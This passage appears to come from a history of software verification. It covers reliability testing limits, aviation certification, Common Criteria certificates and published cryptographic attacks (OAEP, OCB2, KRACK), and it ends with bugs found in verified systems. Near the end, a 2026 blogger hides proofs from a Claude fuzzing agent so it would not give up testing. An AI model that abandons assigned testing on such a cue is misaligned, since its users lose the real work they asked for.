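| 1 in 1,000 | 4,605 hours, or about six months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 53 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 5,250 years |
| 1 in a billion | 525,000 years |

Running a thousand copies at once would cut the last figure to 525 years. If one fails and the programmers fix the fault, the program has changed and the test starts again.

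Testing could show whether Darlington met its target, which allowed each shutdown system to be unavailable for no more than a thousandth of the time. If testers count simulated emergencies instead of hours, the same formula requires about 4,600 without a failure. Ontario Hydro added random tests of this kind, but Parnas was not satisfied with them.

For aircraft, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method can show that software is as reliable as it must be. They considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but these also need impossible amounts of testing. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program. If three versions each fail once in a thousand hours, and independently, all three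 will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But confirming that the failures are independent would require the same impossible amount of testing. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. If testers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then see t hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After any failure-free test, then, the system has only an even chance of running for as long again. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively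 modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from a British defence laboratory, does not dispute this for extreme targets, but argues that reliability can sometimes be quantified and that a supplier who merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

Butler concluded that designers needed proof. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that life-critical systems demand formal mathematical methods, and that these will be manageable only if engineers design the system with them in mind. Proof can deal with faults that no feasible test would reveal, but it does not supply the missing failure rate. Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that their specification, model and proof tool are right, and that the software will never fail if they are. To keep the overall rate below one failure in a billion hours, they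 still have to show that the software would fail less than once in 10 million hours if the proof were worthless. By the formula, that takes 5,250 years of testing.

### When a proof may replace a test in an aircraft

Civil aviation dealt with the problem by not asking for a number. DO-178B, which the American standards body RTCA published in 1992 jointly with its European counterpart, assigns no failure rate to software. The committee had looked at methods of estimating one and found none that it could trust. Instead, the applicant works out the worst that a software failure could contribute to, and more serious consequences bring more work:

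| Level | Worst consequence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | Outside the standard |

The rule for level A is the demanding one. Take a routine that acts if the wheels are on the ground and either the left or the right throttle is idle. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

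| Test | Wheels on ground | Left idle | Right idle | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the left throttle, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right throttle. The outcome changes within each pair. Testing a whole flight-control program this way is expensive, and some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

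Under DO-178B, an applicant could offer a proof only as an "alternative method" and had to persuade the authority to accept it each time. DO-178C, published in December 2011, came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, and a separate standard for tools, DO-330. An applicant may now use proofs for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many, if it can justify their use.

The method has to be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. It may raise false alarms, which waste time but do not reduce safety. Its notation needs an exact mathematical meaning, so there is no doubt about what has been proved.

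The applicant also has to list and justify every assumption. If a proof assumes that a sensor reading never exceeds 5,000, someone has to show from the sensor and its wiring that this is true. The proof of Bentley's binary search assumed integers of unlimited size, which could not have been justified under this rule.

Finally, the applicant must qualify the tool, to a standard that depends on the harm the tool could do. A program that generates flight code could put an error into the aircraft, so at level A it needs the highest of five grades. A proof tool can at worst miss an error that is already there, so it usually needs the lowest grade, or the next one up if the applicant also uses its results to skip some other check. For the lowest grade, the applicant writes down what the tool should do on the project and tests that it does so. In 1979 Harvey Abramson had asked who would verify the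 verifier. Aviation regulators do not require the proof tool itself to be verified, and accept a modest amount of testing.

Giving up tests creates further work. Coverage figures reveal code that no requirement calls for, so an applicant without them has to find such code another way and show that the requirements are complete. If the proof is about the source code, the applicant also needs evidence that the compiler preserved what was proved. Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory because, as *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) notes, a proof still depends on the compiler and hardware.

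### Airbus's unit proofs, and who gets to see them

Airbus was replacing tests with proofs before DO-333 existed. For parts of the most critical software on the A380, and later on the A400M and A350, it replaced unit tests with what it calls unit proof. A unit test checks a single function against its detailed requirements. For a unit proof, an engineer writes those requirements as the P and R of Hoare's P{Q}R. A programmer then writes the function in C.

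Caveat, a tool developed by the French atomic energy commission, works backwards through the code from R to find what must be true at the start. If the statement is y = x + 1 and y must be more than 10 afterwards, x must be more than 9 beforehand. Caveat then tries to prove that P guarantees this. If it cannot, an engineer either helps with the proof or finds a fault in the code or the requirement. When one function calls another, the proof relies on what Airbus has established about the called function, much as Maurer proposed in 1979.

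Airbus has also applied proof to whole programs, though for a weaker property. In 2003 the analyser Astrée showed that the A340's main flight-control program, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero, the errors Bentley had left as an exercise.

DO-178C takes the requirements for the whole system as given and leaves reviewers and system engineers to judge whether the detailed requirements suit the aircraft. The weakness of this division of labour is that software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software pushed the nose down in response to a wrong reading from a single sensor, as it was designed to do, so proving that the code met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

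At the start, the applicant submits a plan to the authority that must disclose any use of formal methods. At the end, it submits a summary of what it did and a list of the exact software and documents involved. Everything else must be available for inspection, and auditors sample it at several stages. Engineers who work for the manufacturer but act on the authority's behalf do much of this checking.

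The public sees almost none of this evidence. The certificate for an aircraft type identifies the approved design and the rules it met, but not which functions have been proved or on what assumptions. Outsiders know about unit proof mainly because engineers at Airbus and its partners have written papers about it. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, an account of trials at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, remarks that industry has less need than researchers to publicise such work. An aircraft maker has to convince its regulator, and would gain little from advertising its product as "proved correct". Aviation has therefore had no equivalent of the VIPER advertisements, but outsiders also cannot check the proofs.

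DO-178C and its supplements are still the usual route to approval. American and European authorities accept them under matching guidance from 2017, which also lets applicants propose another route if they can show that the result is as good. The standards and the guidance all assume that people write requirements and derive the code from them, which does not fit software trained on data.

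## Security certificates and cryptographic proofs that missed the attack, 1993 to 2018

Aviation authorities deal mostly with accidental faults, but a computer that protects secrets also faces attackers who look for whatever its designers left out. An assumption that rarely fails by chance may fail once an attacker targets it. From the 1990s, buyers of such systems relied on government certification under the Common Criteria scheme and on cryptographers' published proofs that their encryption methods were secure. Outsiders often took either one to mean that nobody could break in.

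### What a certificate covers

Agencies in North America and Europe started writing the Common Criteria in 1993 to replace separate national schemes such as the Orange Book. Fifteen countries had accepted the Common Criteria by 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002).

An Orange Book class fixed both a product's security features and how thoroughly evaluators examined them. The Common Criteria separate the two. The vendor writes a *security target*, which describes the product to be evaluated, its security features, and the vendor's assumptions about its surroundings. Atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a guide from an evaluation laboratory, explains that evaluators then judge the product against that document. Vendors can choose whether to adopt a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for a type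 of product, such as operating systems.

The evaluation assurance level (EAL) describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product against its security target. The seven levels survive in the current European edition, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2023* (2023):

| Level | Official description |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
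| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested |

Heiser told students in *Verification and seL4* (2023) that even EAL7 requires only an informal argument about the code itself. The Orange Book's class A1 had the same limit.

A high level is therefore of little use to a buyer who has not read the requirements. Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave a deliberately silly example in which a customer needs a program that paints the screen black, and a vendor has an EAL4 certificate for one that very reliably paints it red.

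In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a government body, supervises the evaluations. The vendor hires a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product, and NIAP validators monitor the work. A laboratory that failed many products might lose customers, so the reliability of the evaluations depends a good deal on the validators.

### Windows 2000 and its cooperative users

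Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on a certificate for Windows 2000, and received it in October 2002 at EAL4. In its press release, Microsoft (2002) said the certificate covered the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" yet achieved by any operating system. In an interview that Microsoft published, an executive also claimed the "highest level of security evaluation".

The press release did not mention the protection profile, which was the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The National Security Agency (NSA) had written it to replace class C2 of the Orange Book, and intended it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It did not intend it for places that face determined, well-funded attackers. The profile assumes, among other things, that:

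- authorized users cooperate;
- administrators are not careless, negligent or hostile;
- every other system that the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules.

No computer connected to the internet satisfies the last assumption. The assumption about administrators is still common. The current errata, Common Criteria (2025), describe administrators as people who typically follow the security target's policies at all times.

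In NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the validators wrote that they expected customers to use the system in "a relatively benign environment", where everyone has clearance for information at the same level of sensitivity. They added that users might not be trustworthy and might try to get round the controls, which is hard to reconcile with the profile's assumption that users are cooperative. They also stated that the report was not a government endorsement.

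An appendix records two decisions in Microsoft's favour. The profile listed two ways of selecting events for a security log, and Windows 2000 had only one. NIAP decided that the profile was meant to accept either, because the standard format had no way to express "or". The profile also required the system to test the machine it ran on. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that the hardware was part of the evaluated product, so there was no separate machine to test, and NIAP eventually agreed. The first decision seems harmless, but the second removed a requirement by changing what counted as part of the product.

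In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro translated the profile into plain English: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and do not install software unless you trust its developer completely. He concluded that Microsoft had spent millions proving that Windows 2000 met "an inadequate set of requirements". He acknowledged that no better operating-system profile existed and that commercial Unix-based systems such as Linux were no better in this respect. He was building a rival research system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7.

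Shapiro wrongly claimed that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The official description, which Jim Hughes (2002) quoted on a cryptography mailing list, includes "a subset of the implementation". Hughes also pointed out that the profile was meant for a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002) replied in *Windows 2000 declared secure* that the people behind the Common Criteria modestly exaggerated their levels so that assurance would not seem impossibly difficult. He also noted that the profile calls for only EAL3, so Microsoft had done more checking than necessary, but against the same weak requirements.

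In the trade press, Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) explained that the certificate showed Windows 2000 could be made secure, not that it was secure. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people kept overstating what an EAL means and that profiles had not caught on as their designers had hoped. Shapiro was right about the main issue. The certificate was true and its assumptions were public, but a customer who read only the announcement would not have known about those assumptions.

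### A stronger certificate and bolder publicity

In November 2008 the California company Green Hills Software announced an "EAL6+" certificate for its INTEGRITY-178B operating system. Green Hills Software (2008) called the product "secure by anyone's definition" and said it made possible control systems "that cannot be hacked". The company belittled its competitors' certificates by quoting the words "inadvertent or casual attempts" from the profile behind them.

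Green Hills had much better evidence than Microsoft. INTEGRITY-178B is a separation kernel, which divides a computer into partitions and lets them affect each other only in permitted ways. *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel* (Richards, 2010) describes a formal analysis built around a theorem about this separation. The company's tests exercised every instruction and branch, and an NSA team then tried to break in and judged that the kernel could resist a highly capable attacker. A company director said the process took more than three years and cost millions of dollars (McHale, 2008, *Green Hills Software obtains EAL6+ operating system security certification*).

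But NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) states that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level". The profile for separation kernels used many requirements of its own, so the correct description was "High Robustness". Like Green Hills, the public record reproduced in sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* simplifies this by listing the product as EAL6+.

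The certificate covered one version of the kernel on one circuit board. The kernel had no file system or user logins, and the evaluated configuration had no device drivers. The validators assumed that trained, trustworthy people would configure it. They also noted that information could still leak slowly between partitions through side effects such as timing. A customer who needed exact limits on these leaks would need an analysis that Green Hills did not normally supply but agreed to support under contract.

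NIAP withdrew the profile in 2011. On its page about the decision, NIAP mentioned scalability, cost and complexity on commodity computers. A spokesman for the rival company SYSGO gave another reason in Avionics International's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), saying that a general profile is inadequate at such high levels because too much depends on the environment where a customer deploys the system. Green Hills still uses the phrase "EAL 6+ High Robustness" in its *Security-Critical Overview*.

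### What a reduction proves

When cryptographers call an encryption method "provably secure", they mean that they have proved a *reduction*, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the method into a solution to some other problem, such as factoring large numbers. An attack is therefore feasible only if someone can solve that problem in a reasonable time. They rely on reductions because, for nearly all practical encryption methods, nobody knows how to prove outright that they are hard to break.

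Michael Rabin's encryption method of 1979 is a simple case. The owner of the key multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product, N. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and transmits the remainder. Suppose somebody has an attack that, given such a remainder, finds a number that produces it. The reduction uses this attack to factor N. With N = 77, it works like this:

1. Pick a number, say 10. Its square, 100, leaves the remainder 23.
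2. Give 23 to the attack. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: they are 10, 32, 45 and 67. Nothing about 23 reveals which one we picked.
3. Suppose the attack returns 32. Since 10² and 32² leave the same remainder, their difference is a multiple of 77. That difference is (32 − 10) × (32 + 10), or 22 × 42.
4. Neither 22 nor 42 is itself a multiple of 77, so each must contain one of its prime factors. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, and 77 = 7 × 11.

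The answer 45 would also work. If the attack returns 10 or 67 (which is 77 − 10), we learn nothing and start again with another number. This takes two attempts on average. The same steps work when N has hundreds of digits, so anyone who can break the method can factor N.

The theorem covers only an attacker who sees encrypted messages. Suppose the attacker can also persuade the key's owner to decrypt something. The attacker picks 10, encrypts it as 23, and sends 23 to the owner, who has an even chance of returning 32 or 45, either of which reveals the primes. This attack uses the same reduction as the proof. Cryptographers call it a chosen-ciphertext attack, and a theorem that does not mention such attacks may be true of a method that they break immediately.

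### OAEP: a gap in the proof

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway designed OAEP, presented in 1994, to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. It prepares a message before the sender encrypts it with RSA or a similar function. The sender adds a row of zeros to the message, picks a random string r, and uses two scrambling functions, G and H, to compute

s = (message and zeros) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s).

The sign ⊕ means adding two strings bit by bit without carrying, so adding the same string twice cancels it out. The sender encrypts s and t together. The recipient decrypts them, recovers r as t ⊕ H(s), uses r to recover the message, and rejects the result if the zeros are missing.

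The proof treated G and H as perfectly random functions that everyone can query and nobody can predict, an idealisation known as the *random oracle model*. A reduction has to answer the attacker's decryption requests without knowing the private key. Bellare and Rogaway reasoned that an attacker could hardly produce a valid ciphertext without querying G and H, so the reduction could find the message in a record of those queries.

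Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that this reasoning has a gap. An attacker who has seen someone else's ciphertext may be able to alter it into another valid one without knowing r.

To see how, imagine an encryption function that leaves s readable and hides t, but lets anyone add a chosen string to the hidden t. The attacker replaces s with s′ = s ⊕ d, where d changes the message but not the zeros, and adds H(s) ⊕ H(s′) to t. The recipient then computes

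r′ = t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′) ⊕ H(s′) = t ⊕ H(s) = r.

The random string is unchanged, so the altered ciphertext decrypts to the original message plus d. The attacker requests that decryption and subtracts d to recover the message. The reduction could not have answered the request, because the attacker never queried G at r.

Shoup proved that no standard reduction can fill the gap for encryption functions in general. But RSA has more structure, and he showed that OAEP is secure with RSA when the public exponent is 3. Another group proved it secure with RSA in general, using the fact that recovering s alone from an RSA ciphertext is as hard as recovering the whole padded message. Both proofs still use the random oracle model.

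OAEP was already in standards and products, but people using it with RSA did not have to replace it. The correction reached engineers quickly. In June 2001 Ashwood told the group writing the web's XML Encryption standard about both results. Programmers working on OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, added a comment to the OAEP code referring readers to Shoup for the "problems with the security proof". ETSI has a copy of the code with this comment.

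The repaired theorem was still weaker than it sounded. Boldyreva (2009) noted in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the reduction is not *tight*, meaning that the method it produces for breaking RSA is much slower or less likely to succeed than the attack it starts from. Suppose a reduction turns an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps into a way of breaking RSA in 2¹⁶⁰ steps, and the best known way takes 2¹¹². The theorem then does not rule out the attack, because the attack would only yield a slower way of breaking RSA than the one already known. Ruling it out would require a tighter reduction or a much longer key.

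### OCB2: a false theorem in an international standard

Rogaway's OCB2, published in 2004, encrypts a message and produces a tag that should reveal any tampering. It became part of an international standard in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018), Inoue and Minematsu wrote that the scheme had been studied extensively and was widely believed secure because of its proofs. They showed that an attacker could forge a message after seeing the encryption of just one other.

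Their simplest forgery can be described in a few lines. Let E be the cipher with its secret key, and let L be a secret string that depends on the key and the message's serial number. OCB2 works on 128-bit blocks, and "len" is a public string that encodes the length of a full block. Multiples of L are computed in a special arithmetic where 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L.

| Message | Encrypted blocks | Tag |
|---|---|---|
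| Two blocks, M₁ and M₂ | C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁), C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ len) | not needed here |
| One block, M | C = M ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len) | E(6L ⊕ M) |

The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block happens to be len. The attacker then sends the recipient a one-block ciphertext, C = C₁ ⊕ len, with the same serial number and the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂. To decrypt it, the recipient computes

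M = C₁ ⊕ len ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len) = 2L ⊕ len.

The correct tag for this M is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len), which equals E(4L ⊕ len). This is the same as M₂ ⊕ C₂, so the recipient accepts a forged message.

OCB2 adds 2L both before and after applying E in the longer message, but only before in the shorter one. The proof relied on a theorem about a building block that holds only if the two uses are not mixed in this way, a condition OCB2 sometimes violated. Noticing this required no new mathematical idea, only a comparison of the theorem's conditions with the way the proof used it, but nobody made that comparison successfully for 14 years.

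At first the attack broke only the protection against tampering. Bertram Poettering then found a weakness in secrecy, and by mid-November *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) showed how to recover messages. The four researchers combined their results in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019). The attacks do not work on OCB1 or OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2, and Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) pointed this out but still called the story "terrifying".

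### WPA2: two proofs and an attack between them

At Mathy Vanhoef's doctoral defense in July 2016, someone asked whether WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, was secure. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, recalls answering that it seemed so: "No attacks in 14 years & proven secure." In 2017, Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2.

A phone joins a WPA2 network by exchanging four messages with the access point. They already share a secret, usually derived from the password. They exchange random numbers and combine them with the secret to make a fresh key. When the third message arrives, the phone installs the key and replies with the fourth. It then numbers each packet it sends and uses the key and the number to generate a string of bits, which it combines with the packet to encrypt it. The phone must never use the same number twice with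 the same key.

Radio messages often get lost, so if the access point does not receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and starts numbering from the beginning. An attacker can force this by blocking the fourth message. Two packets p and q now have the same string k added to them, and

(p ⊕ k) ⊕ (q ⊕ k) = p ⊕ q.

An attacker who can guess p, perhaps because it is a routine request, can work out q.

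Researchers had proved in 2005 that the four messages keep the key secret, and a separate proof covered the encryption. Vanhoef cited both proofs when presenting the attack, and both were correct. KRACK never reveals the key the two sides agreed on, and the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats. The 2005 proof did not model what the phone does once it has the key, so it could not rule out the phone installing it twice.

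*Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the researchers' summary, reports that every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Some Android and Linux devices were even more vulnerable because they installed an all-zero key. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green asked how a formal proof could have missed the attack. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the verification company Galois, drew lessons from it for both formal methods and the way organisations write standards.

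Manufacturers issued patches, but for nearly three years nobody had a formal argument that they worked. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* supplied one in 2020, using the first model detailed enough to reveal KRACK. The analysis was difficult partly because the standard runs to more than 3,000 pages and its mechanisms interact in subtle ways.

### The quarrel over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes objected to the language of these proofs long before the attacks on OCB2 and WPA2. In the first version of *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics "is of limited relevance here". In the version published in the Journal of Cryptology, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) softened this to "often of limited relevance", but still complained that the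 style frequently led to confusing and misleading papers.

They disliked the word "proof" because it suggests complete certainty and a long technical argument that only specialists can judge. They preferred the term "reductionist argument". They did not reject every result, and found that some of the formal claims agreed with common sense.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, replied to Koblitz and Menezes in November 2006 with the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich 2006). He opened it with a saying of the engineer Isidor Goldreich, that one can build a cabin without foundations "but not a lasting building". In the original abstract, he wrote that it "feels ridiculous to answer such a claim". In the version now on his website, he calls the claims "utterly wrong" and accuses Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding 25 years of research.

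Goldreich had also opposed publishing the critique as an ordinary research article. He explained in a later letter that he thought the journal should print it only as a position paper. Koblitz and Menezes would not change the title, so the editor in chief wrote a preface saying that the critique was a position paper.

The dispute spread in 2007, when Koblitz repeated the criticism in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society. Luca Trevisan answered in *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), and several cryptographers wrote letters to the editors. Some argued that a proof of security is an ordinary mathematical proof, and that readers should ask what it proves, whether its assumptions are plausible and whether it is correct. They added that a young field will naturally have more mistakes than an old one. Aaronson (2007), in *My take on the Koblitz affair*, joked that computer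 scientists should feel honoured to receive the contempt mathematicians had once reserved for physicists. Richard Lipton, who had helped to start the quarrel over program proofs in the 1970s, wrote in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) that such systems "can and have been broken".

I think the critics had the better case about the phrase, but Goldreich had the better case about the method. Vanhoef's answer in 2016 shows how easily even a specialist can take "proven secure" as a reason to stop looking for flaws. But Shoup found the gap in OAEP by reading its proof closely and demanding more rigour, and showing that the WPA2 patches worked required a more detailed proof. Without exact theorems, it would have been much harder to say what had gone wrong in any of these cases.

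### More careful theorems

Cryptographers now state more of the conditions in the theorem. The 1994 claim for OAEP covered any suitable one-way function. In 2009 Boldyreva wrote that RSA-OAEP resists chosen-ciphertext attacks in the random oracle model if RSA is hard to break, and that the reduction is not tight. A reader can question each of those conditions separately.

Many theorems also give an upper bound on an attacker's chance of success. For a method like OCB, used with a 128-bit cipher, the bound is typically about q² / 2¹²⁸ for an attacker who sees q encrypted blocks, apart from any weakness in the cipher. After 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 18 terabytes, that is less than one in 280 trillion. After 2⁶⁴ blocks it reaches 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees any security. Some cryptographers were already writing such bounds in the 1990s, so the practice predates the quarrel. A theorem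 with exact numbers can still be false, as OCB2's was.

Definitions of an attack have also become broader. The 2020 analysis of WPA2 lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers, which earlier models ruled out by assuming perfect encryption. But Koblitz and Menezes, in *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), found surprising uncertainty about which definitions are right and argued that even elegant ones leave out many types of attack. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, their later survey of their own critiques, lists attacks that use side channels, such as the time a computer takes to decrypt a message. These depend on the program and the machine as well as the encryption method, and developers of verified libraries such as libcrux have to deal with all of them.

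## Bugs found in verified software, and how the claims were defended, 2009 to 2026

Cryptographers' proofs are about encryption methods, and the proofs behind an Orange Book rating were about designs, so neither covered the code that customers ran. In 2009 a group at the University of New South Wales and NICTA, an Australian research institute, published a machine-checked proof about the C code of an operating-system kernel called seL4. Other researchers proved similar theorems about compilers, distributed databases and cryptographic libraries. People could download and attack these programs, and so find out where verified software fails. Most of the bugs were outside what the proofs covered, and developers and critics argued about whether such bugs counted against the claims.

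### What the seL4 team proved

seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, initially reported that it had verified 7,500 lines of C, but not the boot code or any of the assembly. The proof was 200,000 lines long and written for the proof assistant Isabelle. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and a lot of new research.

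The main theorem about seL4 is that its C code never does anything that an abstract specification forbids. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. SRI had planned a similar chain of proofs from specification to code for SIFT, but the seL4 team completed theirs and checked every step by machine.

In the abstract of the 2009 paper, Klein went further and wrote that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". That was slightly overstated. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the 2009 specification allowed it to pick any that was ready. The C code picks by priority, but a version that ignored priorities would also have satisfied the specification.

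The proof's published assumptions included the correctness of the compiler and the hardware. In 2013 the team removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor. They compiled the kernel as usual, used a tool to translate the machine instructions back into mathematical functions, and had automatic provers check that each function matched the behavior of the C code. Because they checked the compiler's output, they did not need to prove the compiler itself correct.

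Keeping seL4's proof up to date took a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal verification to random testing, recalls that adding one new feature required about a person-year of re-verification. In 1979 Maurer had expected most of an old proof to remain valid after a careful change to the program. That depends on small, stable boundaries between the parts of a program, which members of the seL4 project reported they seldom had in practice. De Millo and colleagues were wrong that nobody would verify a real system, but their concern about maintaining one was reasonable.

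### The "hacker-proof" helicopter

seL4 reached a wider public through a helicopter. In 2012 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and then of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Cofer (2018) describes how one team combined several techniques. They proved properties of the overall architecture, wrote components in languages that rule out common security flaws, and used a verified kernel to keep the components apart.

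In the summer of 2015 a team of professional hackers attacked the Little Bird. They started with access to one part of its computer system and had six weeks to take over the rest, but failed. The kernel was meant to stop a program the attackers already controlled from interfering with the flight software. In an interview with Big Think, Kathleen Fisher, who had managed the programme, described a thin base of verified code under a lot of ordinary software, which can do anything without affecting the overall system.

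*DARPA's HACMS Program*, a short summary by Fisher, claimed only that such systems could be "significantly more secure than current norms". DARPA likewise says the test showed that formal methods can greatly improve security without hurting performance. But Quanta Magazine's headline, *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), made a much bigger claim. WIRED ran the story as *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code*, although the text limits the claim to "key parts" of the system and to "existing technology". Air & Space Forces Magazine called the quadcopter's new software "unhackable".

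Journalists overstated the result, and so did Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, the contractor that led one of the teams. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), he told reporters that the team had proved its systems free of "vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", but no theorem covers every attacker. Less than five months later, researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit the design of ordinary processors to read data that software is supposed to keep private. Nobody has said that either would have worked on the Little Bird, but the seL4 team had been right to list the hardware as an assumption.

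### Testing compilers and distributed systems

The Little Bird test showed that one team had tried for six weeks to break in and failed. Other researchers have counted bugs in verified programs and recorded where each one was.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah published the results of three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Correct compilers would all give the same output, so any difference exposed a bug without anyone having to work out the right answer. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

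One of the compilers was CompCert, whose proof covers its optimisations and most of its other steps. Csmith found errors in the part that reads the source program, which had no proof at the time. It also found an error in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction holds a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but the model omitted this limit, so the compiler could produce an instruction containing −44,432. After the developers fixed these problems, the Utah group tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and could not make it miscompile a program. Every other compiler they tested miscompiled at least one program.

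Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and published their findings in 2017. Such systems keep copies of data on several machines and have to keep the copies consistent when messages get lost or machines fail. After reading and testing the code, the group reported 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
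|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs could crash servers or give clients wrong results. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the program sent messages by a method that allows duplicates. The group found no mistakes in the protocols, which the developers had proved correct and which are the hardest part of such a system to get right.

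### A bug in a program that Lean had proved correct

By 2026 AI systems were both writing and attacking verified programs. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, promoted the result. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format.

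*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from the spring of 2026, describes an attempt to break a verified program by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the code so that the AI agent testing it, a version of Anthropic's Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

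The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes. A damaged ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest value an unsigned 64-bit integer can hold. The sum is then 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23, an integer overflow like the one in Bentley's binary search. The program gets 23 bytes of memory and tries to read far more data into them.

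The other bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. It uses the size stated in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file can make the program try to allocate more memory than the computer has and crash.

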